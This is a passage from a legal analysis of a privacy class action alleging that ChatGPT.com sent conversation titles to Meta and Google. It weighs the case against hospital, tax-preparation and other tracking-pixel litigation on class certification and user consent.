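Sensitive subject matter doesn't guarantee class certification either. A federal judge refused to certify a class of people who said Planned Parenthood's website had let outsiders intercept their information. The judge dismissed their attempt at common evidence as "speculation and conjecture", according to Law360's *Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row*.

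A case against the shoe retailer Rack Room Shoes failed for a similar reason in September 2026. The customers who sued had got past a motion to dismiss a year earlier, but had no reliable evidence that Meta had intercepted their own communications. The judge refused to certify the class and dismissed their claims for lack of standing. *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification* (Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen, 2026) contrasts this with *Adventist*, where the hospital's records could identify every patient who had logged in.

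OpenAI also has account records, which should make its users easier to identify than a shoe shop's visitors. But those records may not show whose browser sent a title to Meta. The patients suing Meta used Meta's own data to make that link, and Couture would probably need to subpoena Meta's data to do the same.

### How ChatGPT compares with a hospital

The biggest difference is people's relationship with the provider. Patients have to tell doctors private things to get treated, and they know that doctors must keep them confidential, so Mura could argue that all patients had the same expectation of their providers. People use ChatGPT for anything from football scores to cancer, and may think of it as a search engine, a colleague or a confidant. Couture will have to show that OpenAI's own conduct led users to expect privacy. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" helps her,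 but it doesn't promise confidentiality as Flo did.

The legal duty is weaker too. HIPAA and the CMIA restrict what hospitals may disclose, and a HIPAA violation can be the separate offence that patients need for the crime-tort exception. Couture can't rely on HIPAA, and probably can't rely on the CMIA either. California treats some companies that design software to maintain medical information as health care providers, but ordinary ChatGPT doesn't obviously fit that description.

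Visiting ChatGPT also reveals almost nothing about a person, because more than a billion people use it. By contrast, someone who logs in to a cancer clinic's portal is probably a patient there, even if the tracking code sends nothing else. Couture therefore has no equivalent of Orrick's patient status class. Even visits that suggest something personal may not be enough. In April, a judge dismissed a case brought by users of food bank websites, as Hanson (2026) reported in *Meta, Food Banks Beat Pixel Privacy Suit For Now*.

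The kind of page involved helps Couture. A saved ChatGPT conversation resembles a patient portal more than a public article about diabetes, because only the account holder can open it unless they share it. OpenAI would find it hard to argue, as hospitals have, that the user was only reading something available to everyone. The distinction in *Vita* helps Couture less clearly. ChatGPT users exchange messages with software, and the Massachusetts court was thinking of messages between people.

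Couture's strongest advantage over many patients may be that ChatGPT users describe their concerns in their own words. A hospital visitor mostly chooses from pages that the hospital has written, and someone who opens the page on brain tumours could be the student in the health department's example. A person who types a question about a lump they found on Sunday reveals much more about why they are asking. ChatGPT users can also raise subjects that hospital websites don't cover, such as a hidden debt or a violent husband.

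The title preserves only part of that advantage. "Breast Lump Concerns" suggests a worried person more strongly than the address of a hospital's breast cancer page, but it doesn't show whose lump it is. If ChatGPT had titled the same conversation "Insurance Timing Question", Meta would have learned less from it than from the MedStar patient's search for diabetes.

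## How did the argument fare against tax-preparation sites?

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to let customers of three large tax-preparation websites sue Meta as a class, mainly because it would have taken too much work to establish whose tax information Meta had received. Reporters had found in 2022 that the sites were sending Meta some of the facts that tax returns ask for. The customers lost this ruling even though every return asks for the same kinds of facts, which makes tax returns look better suited to a class action than ChatGPT conversations.

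### What the tax sites sent

The Markup's *Tax Filing Websites Have Been Sending Users’ Financial Information to Facebook* (2022) appeared on 22 November, five months after the same newsroom's investigation of hospital websites. Its reporters found the Meta Pixel on the sites of H&R Block, TaxAct and TaxSlayer. The code sent Meta names and email addresses, and often details of people's income, filing status and refunds. Customers who later sued Meta described what each site had sent, and Judge P. Casey Pitts summarised their allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2025):

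- **TaxAct** allegedly sent filing status, refund amounts and adjusted gross income, which is income after certain deductions.
- **H&R Block** allegedly sent data about health savings accounts and about college tuition grants and expenses.
- **TaxSlayer** allegedly sent phone numbers and names, including the names of dependents.

The pixel sent income rounded to the nearest thousand dollars and refunds to the nearest hundred, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Prep Websites Sent Clients’ Financial Data to Facebook* (2022). This rounding does little to protect privacy, since someone who earned $61,430 would still show up as earning $61,000.

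TurboTax, a rival owned by Intuit, used the same pixel without sending any tax information. Intuit used it only on the login page, where it sent just usernames and last sign-in dates, according to Engadget's *Tax prep websites have been sending sensitive financial data to Facebook*. So finding a pixel on a website doesn't prove that the site sent private data.

Spokespeople for H&R Block, TaxAct and TaxSlayer said they hadn't known that Facebook was collecting this information. All three companies soon took the pixel off their tax-filing pages, but on 23 November TaxAct was still sending financial information to Google Analytics.

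A group of senators and representatives published their own report in July 2023. According to *Litigation Minute*, a briefing from the law firm K&L Gates, they alleged, as the press had, that tax sites had sent out the financial information of millions of people. A court needs to know what Meta received about the people who are suing, and this allegation is about customers as a group.

The pixel also sent the addresses of the pages people opened. One H&R Block customer wanted to know whether they could claim a boyfriend on their taxes, and Meta allegedly received an address ending in "claiming-boyfriend-on-taxes". Thousands of similar addresses concerned subjects such as lotteries, loans and COVID-19. These addresses are the closest parallel in the tax cases to ChatGPT's conversation titles because they summarise in a few words what a person wanted to know, though they contain no figures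 from anyone's tax return.

### The customers' case against Meta

The first suit came nine days after The Markup's article. Anonymous H&R Block customers sued Meta, accusing it of breaking its promises to users and violating privacy laws, according to The Markup's *Meta Sued for Collecting Financial Information Through Tax Filing Websites* (2022). The suit became part of a combined case, *In re Meta Pixel Tax Filing Cases*. Unlike Couture, who is suing the company that allegedly sent the data, these customers sued the company that received it.

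Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its policies disclosed the data collection and that it forbade websites to send it sensitive information. In March 2024, Pitts ruled that consent and intent were questions of fact that needed evidence, and he let several wiretapping and privacy claims go ahead, according to a summary in Midpage's *In re Meta Pixel Tax* (2024). He dismissed other claims, including an accusation that Meta "stole" taxpayers' property, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Dodge Online Taxpayers' Privacy Claims*.

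In May 2025, the customers added a claim under CIPA section 638.51, which prohibits installing or using a pen register without a court order. A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers someone dialled. California's definition is broad enough to include software that records an electronic communication's routing or addressing information, but not its contents. Meta objected that the pixel couldn't be a pen register because the customers already alleged that it captured contents. Pitts disagreed, reasoning that Meta's reading would let a company escape the pen register law by collecting even more private information.

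Couture didn't make a pen register claim in her May complaint. Such a claim might fit the cookies and the session ID, which probably aren't the contents of a communication, but since *Popa* federal courts have been reluctant to treat the collection of such data as an injury.

In August 2025, the tax customers asked Pitts to certify eight classes. According to MLex's *Plaintiffs in US Meta Pixel tax filing tracking case seek class certification* (2025), the proposed classes covered users of H&R Block and TaxAct. They were for pen register, eavesdropping and wiretapping claims, and for an order against Meta. The customers didn't seek a class for TaxSlayer users.

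### Why the judge refused

Pitts turned down all eight on 30 March 2026, for different reasons.

The TaxAct classes failed because they lacked a suitable representative. Only one named plaintiff had used TaxAct, and nothing in Meta's database confirmed that Meta had collected any of her data, according to a review of April's privacy rulings on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. Trevino (2026) explains in *Court Denies Class Certification in Meta Pixel Case* that, at class certification, a plaintiff must show that the injury more likely than not occurred.

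The classes seeking an order to stop the tracking failed because Meta hadn't collected data from any named plaintiff since 2023, so none of them could show that Meta was likely to do so again.

The H&R Block customers who wanted damages came closest to certification. Pitts agreed that there were enough of them, that they had legal questions in common, and that the named plaintiffs had typical claims and were adequate representatives. But in a damages class the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, a test called predominance, and the customers failed it because of a time limit.

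1. CIPA claims expire after one year, and the data in this case was several years old.
2. A class action stops the clock for everyone who fits the class described in the complaint. This is known as *American Pipe* tolling, after a Supreme Court case.
3. The complaint described people whose "tax filing information" Meta had obtained. When the plaintiffs sought certification, they asked instead for everyone who had visited the site and whose data appeared in Meta's database.
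4. The wider group included people about whom Meta held only an IP address or the address of a general page. The clock hadn't stopped for them, so their claims were too late.
5. Separating them from the people with valid claims would have meant going through about nine terabytes of data, file by file.

Pitts wrote that the expansion "necessarily raises individualized questions as to what information was collected" from each person, as quoted in MLex's *Plaintiffs in US Meta tax-filing tracking case denied class certification* (2026). Trevino reports that Pitts also distinguished sensitive data from data in general. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that page addresses always disclose tax information. The boyfriend page's address might disclose it, but the address of H&R Block's home page wouldn't.

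Meta's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), explains the change of definition by saying the evidence showed that Meta had received no tax-filing information about any of the plaintiffs, who "then pivoted" to much broader classes. The firm was announcing its own victory, and the other published accounts make slightly weaker claims. The plaintiffs may also have had a practical reason, since listing everyone in a database is simpler than deciding whose entries count as tax information.

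If Gibson Dunn is right, the plaintiffs had no good options. The broad class ran into the time limit, and none of the plaintiffs could have represented a narrow class of people whose tax information had reached Meta.

Pitts did not decide whether Meta broke the law, and the named plaintiffs can continue with their own claims. Federal rules gave them 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit to review his decision. Law360's timeline of the litigation, *In Re Meta Pixel Tax Filing Cases*, still ended with the denial in May 2026. No reports of an appeal or a second attempt at certification had surfaced by early December.

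### Suits against the tax companies

In February 2024, TaxAct agreed to a settlement with its customers worth more than $23 million, including nearly $15 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *TaxAct Reaches $23 Million Taxpayer Data-Sharing Settlement* (2024). Top Class Actions estimated payments of about $18.65 each, with more for some Californians and couples who filed jointly. TaxAct didn't admit wrongdoing. The hospital averages of $3.50 to $5 aren't directly comparable, because they also count people who never filed a claim.

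Connecticut then obtained a $275,000 settlement from TaxAct. Investigators found that between 2018 and 2022 the company had disclosed to Meta and Google customers' rounded incomes and refunds, and details such as whether they gave to charity or paid student loan interest, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $275,000 Settlement with TaxAct* (2026). TaxAct's privacy notices had promised to protect customers' privacy.

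A state attorney general doesn't need to certify a class, so Connecticut avoided the problem that defeated the customers in the case against Meta. Its settlement also requires TaxAct to record which data its trackers collect and to scan its website regularly. If OpenAI kept similar records, they would show much of what ChatGPT.com sent.

H&R Block has fought to keep its customers out of court, relying on an online agreement that requires them to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days. A customer named Hunt sued H&R Block, Meta and Google in 2023, and by June 2024 a judge had ordered him to arbitrate, according to *Class Action Claims H&R Block Secretly Shares Consumers’ Tax Return Info*. Courts in Pennsylvania and New York have enforced the same agreement.

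In October 2025, in *Rios v. HRB Digital*, Judge Edward Chen refused to enforce H&R Block's arbitration agreement because he found it unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. He objected partly to a rule that allows only a few test cases to proceed at a time when 25 or more customers with the same lawyers bring similar claims. H&R Block has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Shaw's *H&R Block appeals ruling in tax data privacy class action*.

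Arbitration could also matter for ChatGPT users, because OpenAI's US terms of use have contained an arbitration clause. OpenAI reportedly hasn't asked Judge Huff to send Couture to arbitration, and doing so may become harder the longer it argues the case in court.

### From what a site can send to what it sent

The network traffic in Couture's complaint is evidence of what ChatGPT.com could send, but not of what it sent about her. The tax customers had similar evidence, plus access to Meta's records, and still couldn't prove enough about themselves.

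In April 2026, a judge in the Southern District of California, where Couture is suing, took a strict view of what a plaintiff has to disclose. A man had booked a dental appointment online and then started seeing ads for dental products. He didn't say what treatment he had booked, citing his privacy. The judge dismissed his suit for lack of standing, because the court couldn't assess whether he had suffered any real harm without knowing what he had disclosed. Couture's May complaint also doesn't specify what information was disclosed.

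Finding one person's data can also be difficult. According to Baker Donelson's *CIPA Class Certification Denied*, the advertising company in *Lewis v. Magnite* could find the lead plaintiff's data only after he located its identifier in his browser with an expert's help. The judge noted that one person could have several identifiers and that people sharing a device could have the same one. Couture is in a better position because Facebook IDs and OpenAI's account records point to particular people.

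OpenAI's lawyers may also look into how carefully Couture guards her privacy elsewhere. In July 2026, a Florida judge dismissed a tracking case against the online pet pharmacy PetMed Express. The named plaintiffs never read privacy policies and had freely shared the same information in public.

Even if Couture obtains Meta's records, Meta's filter for sensitive data may have removed the most revealing titles from them. She would then need other evidence that ChatGPT.com sent those titles.

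### The case for a single class of ChatGPT users

Couture's best reply is that the same code ran for everyone. Her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, write that the trackers send data the same way on every website that uses them, and that OpenAI acted on "grounds generally applicable to the Class". They list eight questions common to all the users, such as whether OpenAI intentionally installed wiretaps and whether Meta and Google are outside eavesdroppers. The subject of a conversation doesn't matter for the main wiretap claims, and none of the eight questions concerns it, so Huff could answer most of them once for everybody.

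ChatGPT's design makes this argument stronger than it was for the tax customers, because almost any ChatGPT title reveals what someone asked about, while many people visit a tax site without revealing anything about their taxes. The data from ChatGPT.com should therefore contain far fewer generic entries than the H&R Block data, although the code may sometimes have sent its report before the title was ready.

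ChatGPT users also dealt with one website and one company's policies. In *Magnite*, people had visited many sites with different privacy policies and cookie banners, so the judge would have had to work out what each of them had agreed to. The question of consent is more likely to have the same answer for most ChatGPT users.

A similar argument has succeeded against WebMD, a health information website. Hunton's *US District Court Grants Motion for Class Certification in VPPA Case* describes how a judge certified a class of people who said WebMD had told Facebook which videos they watched. The judge reasoned that the Pixel's records could identify the class members and would also settle the main question for each of them. The federal law in that case, the Video Privacy Protection Act, covers videos on any subject, much as the wiretap laws cover any conversation. Hunton's lawyers add that such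 rulings are relatively rare, though another judge certified four classes of patients against Meta this October.

The argument's weak point is that the same code doesn't always send the same data. In *Ingraham v. Capital One*, a judge refused to certify a class of the bank's website users because the data collected depended on each person's browsing and their device and browser settings, according to Constangy's *Website "tracking" lawsuits may not be appropriate class actions*. The judge would have had to ask, for each person, "what, if any, data was shared", as quoted in FBT Gibbons' *Three Keys to Defeating Class Certification in Pixel Cases*. The tests of ChatGPT suggest that the data it sends also differs by subscription plan and browser.

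The time limit should cause Couture less trouble than it caused the H&R Block customers. The class in her May complaint already includes everyone whose identifying information and communications reached outside companies, whatever they discussed. If her lawyers later narrowed it to people who discussed health or money, everyone left would still have been in the original class, so the May complaint would have paused the time limit for them. But the one-year limit could rule out CIPA claims over conversations from before 13 May 2025, unless Huff accepts that users couldn't have discovered the tracking sooner.

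### Everyone, or only people who asked about health and money?

Couture could keep the broad class or ask for one limited to people whose chat titles concerned health or money. Either class would depend on records that OpenAI, Meta and Google hold.

| | All users | Health or money only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's records | Accounts, dates of use and saved titles | The same, with the titles sorted by subject |
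| Meta's and Google's records | Any title received with a user's identifier | A health or money title received with a user's identifier |
| Standing | Doubtful for people with ordinary titles | Stronger, though some titles reveal little |
| Main difficulty | Millions of people who may have no injury | Deciding which titles qualify |

Neither set of records would be complete. OpenAI may no longer have the titles of conversations that users deleted, and Meta's records would help only with titles it kept and could link to an account.

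The broad class could survive even if people with ordinary titles have suffered no injury. In *Olean Wholesale Grocery v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022), the Ninth Circuit set no maximum number of uninjured people in a class, as long as common questions still predominate. But every class member must have standing to receive damages in federal court, so Huff would want to know how Couture's lawyers planned to separate the injured members from the uninjured.

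A class limited to health or money would require sorting titles by subject at the start. Software could do this, since OpenAI already uses it to classify messages by subject for its research. But mistakes matter more in a lawsuit than in a study of general trends. Suppose 50,000 of a million titles concern health, the same share OpenAI estimates for messages. If the software found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other titles, it would add 9,500. Almost one in six of the titles it selected would be wrong, and OpenAI could dispute each one.

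Couture's lawyers could avoid some of those disputes with a fixed list of words, such as the names of diseases and drugs, because anyone could check whether a title contained one. But using the list would include a student's conversation titled "Chemotherapy Explained" and miss one titled "Insurance Timing Question", even if the user had just found a lump.

They could also ask for both classes, using the broad one for the wiretap claims and the narrow one for invasion of privacy, where the subject matters most. Couture would have to belong to the narrow class to represent it, and proving that would require the kind of evidence the tax customers reportedly lacked.

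## Did ChatGPT users consent by accepting the privacy policy?

OpenAI's main defence is that Couture agreed to the data sharing she is suing over, but the policy it relies on changed two weeks before she sued. Until 30 April 2026, OpenAI told Americans that it didn't share their personal data for targeted advertising. Her lawyers recorded their Super Bowl example on 28 April, before the change. OpenAI can still argue that Meta and Google received the data as its vendors, which the older policy allowed. That argument depends on what the two companies were free to do with the data.

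### The defence as OpenAI filed it

OpenAI argues that consent bars all of Couture's claims, according to MediaPost. In the July motion, quoted by Marketing Edge, its lawyers wrote that she consented by typing prompts "and/or creating a ChatGPT account". In the August motion, OpenAI also argues that Couture, who says she uses Facebook and Google too, accepted terms in which all three companies disclose their data practices, MLex reports. OpenAI also points out that its policy makes no exception for questions about health or budgeting.

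Users' consent would defeat the claims in different ways. Under CIPA, OpenAI presumably consented by installing the code, so only the user's consent is missing. The intrusion claim would fail because, legally, a person who agrees to something can't call it an intrusion. Couture's federal claim depends on the crime-tort exception, and she would have trouble naming the crime or tort if users agreed to the sharing.

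The defendant must prove consent. Judge Huff can read the policy at this stage, but to dismiss the case on this ground she would have to find that the policy has only one reasonable meaning. Otherwise the question must wait for evidence, as Judge Pitts decided when Meta raised consent in the tax case.

### What OpenAI told users before and after 30 April 2026

The older wording appears in OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), dated 27 June, which also includes a section for residents of US states. The newer wording is in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May.

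| | June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors and service providers | May receive personal data, but process it only on OpenAI's instructions | The same |
| Advertising partners | Not among the listed recipients | "Select marketing partners who are not service providers" receive limited information |
| Selling data | OpenAI doesn't sell it | The same |
| Sharing for targeted advertising | OpenAI doesn't do it | OpenAI may do it unless the user opts out |
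| Cookies | For running the service and improving users' experience | Some marketing partners may also receive information through them |

The important change came on 30 April. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a software-written comparison of saved copies of the policy, shows that the denial of targeted advertising was present on 22 April but gone by 1 May. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), the new text was the first to say explicitly that OpenAI shared user information with outside marketing partners to target ads. The company had been testing ads inside ChatGPT since February and had an internal target of $2.4 billion in ad revenue for the year. The wording about marketing partners, though, concerns OpenAI's own ads on other companies' sites.

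OpenAI can't have made that change in response to the lawsuits, because Saje Lim didn't file the first one until 5 May. The 18 May version came five days after Couture sued and seems not to have changed the wording on marketing partners. OpenAI also made smaller edits in between. On 2 May, it added a statement that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer things about users, according to ConductAtlas. The June 2025 policy had contained nearly the same sentence, so OpenAI may have dropped it by accident. The statement doesn't cover what Meta infers.

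Accepting a new policy can't count as consent to what happened under the old one. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit held that CIPA section 631 requires consent before the interception. The new wording was in force for only 13 days of the year before Couture sued, the period for which CIPA's time limit most clearly allows claims.

### What a reasonable user would understand

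Hardly anyone reads a privacy policy, but that doesn't help Couture much, because courts generally ask what a reasonable person would have understood from reading it.

The leading recent case is *Calhoun v. Google*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2024. The plaintiffs were Chrome users who had chosen not to sync the browser with their Google accounts. Google had said in Chrome's privacy notice that the browser wouldn't send it users' stored personal information unless they turned on sync. The plaintiffs alleged that Google collected their browsing data anyway. Google relied on its general privacy policy, where it disclosed that it collected such data from sites using its services.

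The trial judge ruled for Google, reasoning that other browsers sent the same data, so the general policy applied and the Chrome notice did not. The Ninth Circuit reversed because an ordinary user couldn't be expected to work that out. It told the trial court to ask whether a reasonable user reading the various disclosures would think they were consenting to this particular collection. Google could not simply rely on a general disclosure while promoting Chrome with a more reassuring one.

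OpenAI's position has a similar weakness. It discloses in general terms that personal data, including prompts, may go to vendors. But until 30 April it also said it didn't share personal data for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising", meaning ads based on what someone does across different companies' sites. A reader who found both statements would reasonably conclude that a hosting company might handle their prompts, but that Facebook wouldn't get the subject of a conversation for advertising.

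OpenAI also offered a reassurance with the new policy, writing on a help page about its marketing, "We do not share your conversations with these marketing partners." It says the partners receive identifiers, such as cookie IDs and hashed email addresses, and basic facts, such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson also said the company wasn't sharing chat content.

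In court, however, OpenAI argues that users agreed to the disclosure of their "query topics". The two statements are compatible if the topics went only to vendors, or if a title isn't part of a conversation. The second reading seems strained, because ChatGPT writes the title from the conversation. OpenAI's examples of what it shares also include a visit to a page about one of its products, which is a very different kind of information from a conversation's title.

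*Calhoun* doesn't guarantee Couture a win on consent. Courts have ruled for companies whose disclosures matched what they did:

- In *Hammerling v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over data from other companies' Android apps, because Google had disclosed in its policy that it collected such activity.
- In *Lakes v. Ubisoft* (2025), a California federal judge dismissed a Meta Pixel case against a video game company. Its customers had seen a cookie banner and accepted a privacy policy that covered sharing with advertising partners.
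- In September 2026, another California federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Meta of capturing "voiceprints", digital profiles of people's voices, through its messaging platforms. The plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says* reports that the judge in the voiceprint case had said beforehand that Meta's privacy and use terms would be "controlling". OpenAI will probably want Huff to take the same approach. But that plaintiff was suing Meta over its own services, under terms he had accepted, while Couture's complaint is that OpenAI passed information to Meta and Google. And if OpenAI's terms are controlling, they include the sentence in which it denied sharing data for targeted advertising.

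*Ubisoft* is the closer precedent, since it also involved a website's owner and the Meta Pixel. It would help OpenAI most with conversations after 30 April, when the policy mentioned marketing partners. But OpenAI described the information as "limited", and nothing in the policy suggested that it included the subject of a chat.

### Were Meta and Google only vendors?

OpenAI has good grounds for saying that prompts may go to vendors. In its 2025 policy, it counted prompts as personal data and disclosed that vendors could receive such data. It didn't need to add that this included prompts about illness or debt, because a cloud company that stores ChatGPT conversations has to store all of them.

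But OpenAI promised that vendors would process personal data on its instructions and "only in the course of performing their duties to us". Users who accepted that sentence agreed to let vendors handle their data on OpenAI's behalf, but not obviously to share it with an advertising company that could add it to its own records about them.

Google fits the 2025 list of vendors better than Meta does. The list includes "web analytics services", and Google Analytics is the best-known one. It also includes hosting, customer service and payment companies, but no advertising companies. The Meta Pixel provides some analytics, so OpenAI could try to place it in the same category, but website owners use it mainly for advertising. OpenAI's case for Google is weaker if PPC Land is right that one of the requests in the complaint went to Google Ads.

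The scope of consent therefore depends partly on whether Meta and Google could use the data for themselves. This also matters under CIPA section 631, because a company can record its own conversations, but judges disagree about when a service it hires counts as an outsider. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge compared a software vendor to a tape recorder held by its customer, because nothing suggested that the vendor used the data for its own purposes. Other judges ask only whether the vendor is capable of using the data that way.

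*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) shows how much the choice of test can matter. People who had phoned the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon objected that Google's AI software was listening in. Google replied that it was only a tool for those companies and couldn't train its models on the calls without their permission. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Google was plausibly capable of using the calls to improve its AI, whether or not it had done so. On that view, Couture wouldn't have to prove at this stage that Meta or Google used a title.

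Meta's standard terms for the Pixel let it use the data to personalise what people see and to improve its products. Google gives website owners more control, including a setting for whether it may use their Analytics data to improve its own services. Both companies also offer restricted modes for US privacy laws (Meta's Limited Data Use and Google's restricted data processing), in which they agree to act more like service providers. OpenAI's choice of settings could decide much of the consent question, but it hasn't become public.

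An example in California's privacy regulations helps Couture. A clothing company gives a social network its customers' email addresses so that the network can find their accounts and show them ads. Under the regulations, the network can't do this as a service provider. If Google used hashed email addresses from ChatGPT in this way for OpenAI, the example suggests that Google wasn't acting as a vendor.

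She can't sue over this directly, because the law behind the regulations allows individuals to sue only over certain data breaches. She could still use it to interpret the policy, since OpenAI wrote that it was using state privacy laws' definitions of terms such as "targeted advertising".

OpenAI contradicts its own policy if it says that Meta and Google were free to use the titles before 30 April. If it instead says that they were only vendors in that period, it may have to prove that they weren't free to use the titles, using contracts and settings that Huff can't normally consider on a motion to dismiss.

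### Consent through Facebook's and Google's terms

The second route does not depend on OpenAI's policy. Facebook tells its users in its terms that it collects data about them from other websites. In *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), the case about people who had read about cancer on health organisations' sites, the Ninth Circuit held that users had consented by accepting those terms. The court found that Facebook did not need to list medical websites separately.

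Judge Orrick took a narrower view in the hospital litigation, finding in 2022 that Meta's general notice didn't establish consent because Meta hadn't specifically told users that it might obtain health data from their dealings with their own medical providers. Express Scripts' consent argument also failed for health information.

The title of a ChatGPT conversation falls somewhere between these cases. It comes from a private exchange, like a message to a hospital, but OpenAI is not a medical provider. A Facebook user who knows that shops report their visits might still be surprised that a chatbot reports the topics of their conversations.

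This route also can't cover the whole class, because people without a Facebook or Google account never accepted that company's terms. Those without a Facebook account may have weaker claims, though, because Meta would have had more difficulty identifying them.

### The "doctor or close friend" reply

According to Shopifreaks, Couture responds to the consent defence by arguing that OpenAI encourages people to confide in ChatGPT as they would in a doctor or a close friend.

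*Calhoun* gives this some legal weight, because the Ninth Circuit considered both Google's general policy and how it had promoted Chrome. People don't expect a doctor to tell Facebook what an appointment was about. If OpenAI encouraged users to think of ChatGPT as they would a doctor, a reasonable user might read "vendors" to mean the companies that keep the service running.

The argument is limited because encouraging people to talk about their health is not the same as promising confidentiality. The phrase "healthcare ally" could just as easily describe a fitness app, and OpenAI can reply that its policy was available to anyone who wondered. Couture would also have to explain how publicity from January 2026 could have affected what people understood in 2025. The old sentence about targeted advertising is probably better evidence for her, although published accounts of her amended complaint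 don't mention it.

Companies that made firmer promises, such as Flo and TaxAct, have found it harder to rely on users' consent. In 2023, BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing users' email addresses and health information with Facebook and others for advertising. BetterHelp had told people that their health information would stay private between them and their counsellor.

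OpenAI's denial of targeted advertising was more technical than those promises. It appeared near the end of the policy, in a section on state privacy laws, and probably few users chose ChatGPT because of it. But OpenAI's defence depends on users being bound by a policy most of them never opened, so the company can't easily object that they never read the denial.

Hospitals and tax preparers also can't rely as heavily on a general policy. Under HIPAA, a patient must sign an authorisation that describes the information, names who will receive it and explains why. The health department has said that accepting a cookie banner doesn't count as authorisation. Tax preparers generally need a signed consent that names the recipient and the purpose before they disclose information from a customer's return. No comparable law makes OpenAI ask users separately before it discloses a conversation about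 an illness, so a court would have to base any such limit on the policy itself or on what users reasonably expected.

### People without accounts

Couture's proposed class doesn't seem to be limited to account holders. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* describes the class as US residents who visited ChatGPT.com and entered queries. OpenAI has let people use ChatGPT that way without signing up since 2024.

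People who create an account at least go through a screen that mentions the terms. For everyone else, OpenAI has used a line of text near the chat box saying that by sending a message, they agree to its terms. That is presumably why its lawyers wrote "and/or". In the Ninth Circuit, such a notice generally binds users only if it is reasonably conspicuous and they do something that clearly signals agreement. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the court refused to hold a customer to a fitness company's terms, partly because clicking "Continue" on its website didn't clearly mean accepting them.

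A ruling on another chatbot is less encouraging for OpenAI. In August 2026, Elon Musk's xAI tried to move a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas, relying on a clause in its terms. A California federal judge refused because neither Grok's sign-up nor its chat screens gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The dispute was about where to sue, not about consent to data sharing. Still, if a notice is too inconspicuous to hold users to a choice of court, a company will struggle to show that it told them where their prompts would go. Huff would have to look at ChatGPT's own screens, which may be clearer.

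For the allegation about Google, this may affect few people, since the researchers in Madrid saw only logged-in users' titles go to Google.

### Cookie banners and settings

The same researchers found that rejecting cookies made no difference. If that holds up, it is a serious problem for OpenAI, because someone who clicked "reject" refused consent. OpenAI could argue that the banner covered cookies, not page titles, but few users would see the distinction.

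OpenAI has a better defence against claims from users who accepted cookies, depending on what the banner told them. It can record these choices in the browser. Its *Cookie policy* lists one consent cookie for chatgpt.com that lasts six months, and separate ones for analytics and marketing on openai.com that last a year. Many of the cookies from 2025 will have expired or been deleted, so OpenAI may be unable to show what a particular user chose unless it also kept records on its servers.

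From 30 April, ChatGPT accounts also had a setting called Marketing Privacy. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that free users had marketing cookies turned on by default. The Decoder adds that WIRED found the setting on in two free accounts, a tiny sample, but not for paying users. OpenAI had emailed users about the change, which helps its defence, but leaving a setting on its default is weak evidence of agreement. OpenAI also says that someone who opts out without logging in has to do so again in every browser they use.

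After the lawsuit, OpenAI still planned to use advertising trackers. A summary of its August cookie policy, *Cookie Policy* (2026), lists marketing cookies from Meta, Google, TikTok, Reddit, LinkedIn and Bing across chatgpt.com and two other OpenAI sites. This is consistent with the Stony Brook finding that OpenAI had removed the trackers that collected titles, since a site can set an advertising cookie without sending the page's title.

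Differences among users could help OpenAI even if its privacy policy doesn't. Some users rejected cookies, while others accepted them, had no account, or joined after the policy changed. After the Ninth Circuit revived *Calhoun*, Google argued that many Chrome users had learned about the data collection from other sources and had consented by continuing to use the browser. In June 2025, the trial judge refused to certify a class because she would have had to examine what each user knew. OpenAI could make the same argument about anyone who read the news coverage of Couture's lawsuit in May and kept using ChatGPT.

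## What protects a conversation with an AI assistant, and what could this case change?

In the United States, whether information is confidential depends mostly on who holds it. Doctors, lawyers and tax preparers must protect what people tell them, but the company behind a general chatbot usually has no such duty, even if someone tells it the same things. Couture is therefore relying mainly on wiretapping laws, which cover communications on any subject. If she succeeds, AI companies not covered by medical and financial privacy laws would have a strong reason to take more care with people's conversations.

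### One sentence, three recipients

Suppose a man writes, "My psychiatrist says I have bipolar disorder, and my employer doesn't know." He could send this to a hospital through its patient portal, or type it into a search engine or ChatGPT.

| | Hospital | Search engine | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep it confidential | HIPAA and state medical privacy laws | In most states, none specific to health | The same as for a search engine |
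| Passing it to an advertising company | Requires his written authorisation | Depends on the company's policy and his state | The same as for a search engine |
| Protection from use as evidence | Often, through a privilege for therapy or medical treatment | No privilege | No established privilege |

Legally, ChatGPT is much closer to the search engine than to the hospital. Wiretapping laws are the main exception, since they could apply in all three cases if an outsider intercepted the sentence.

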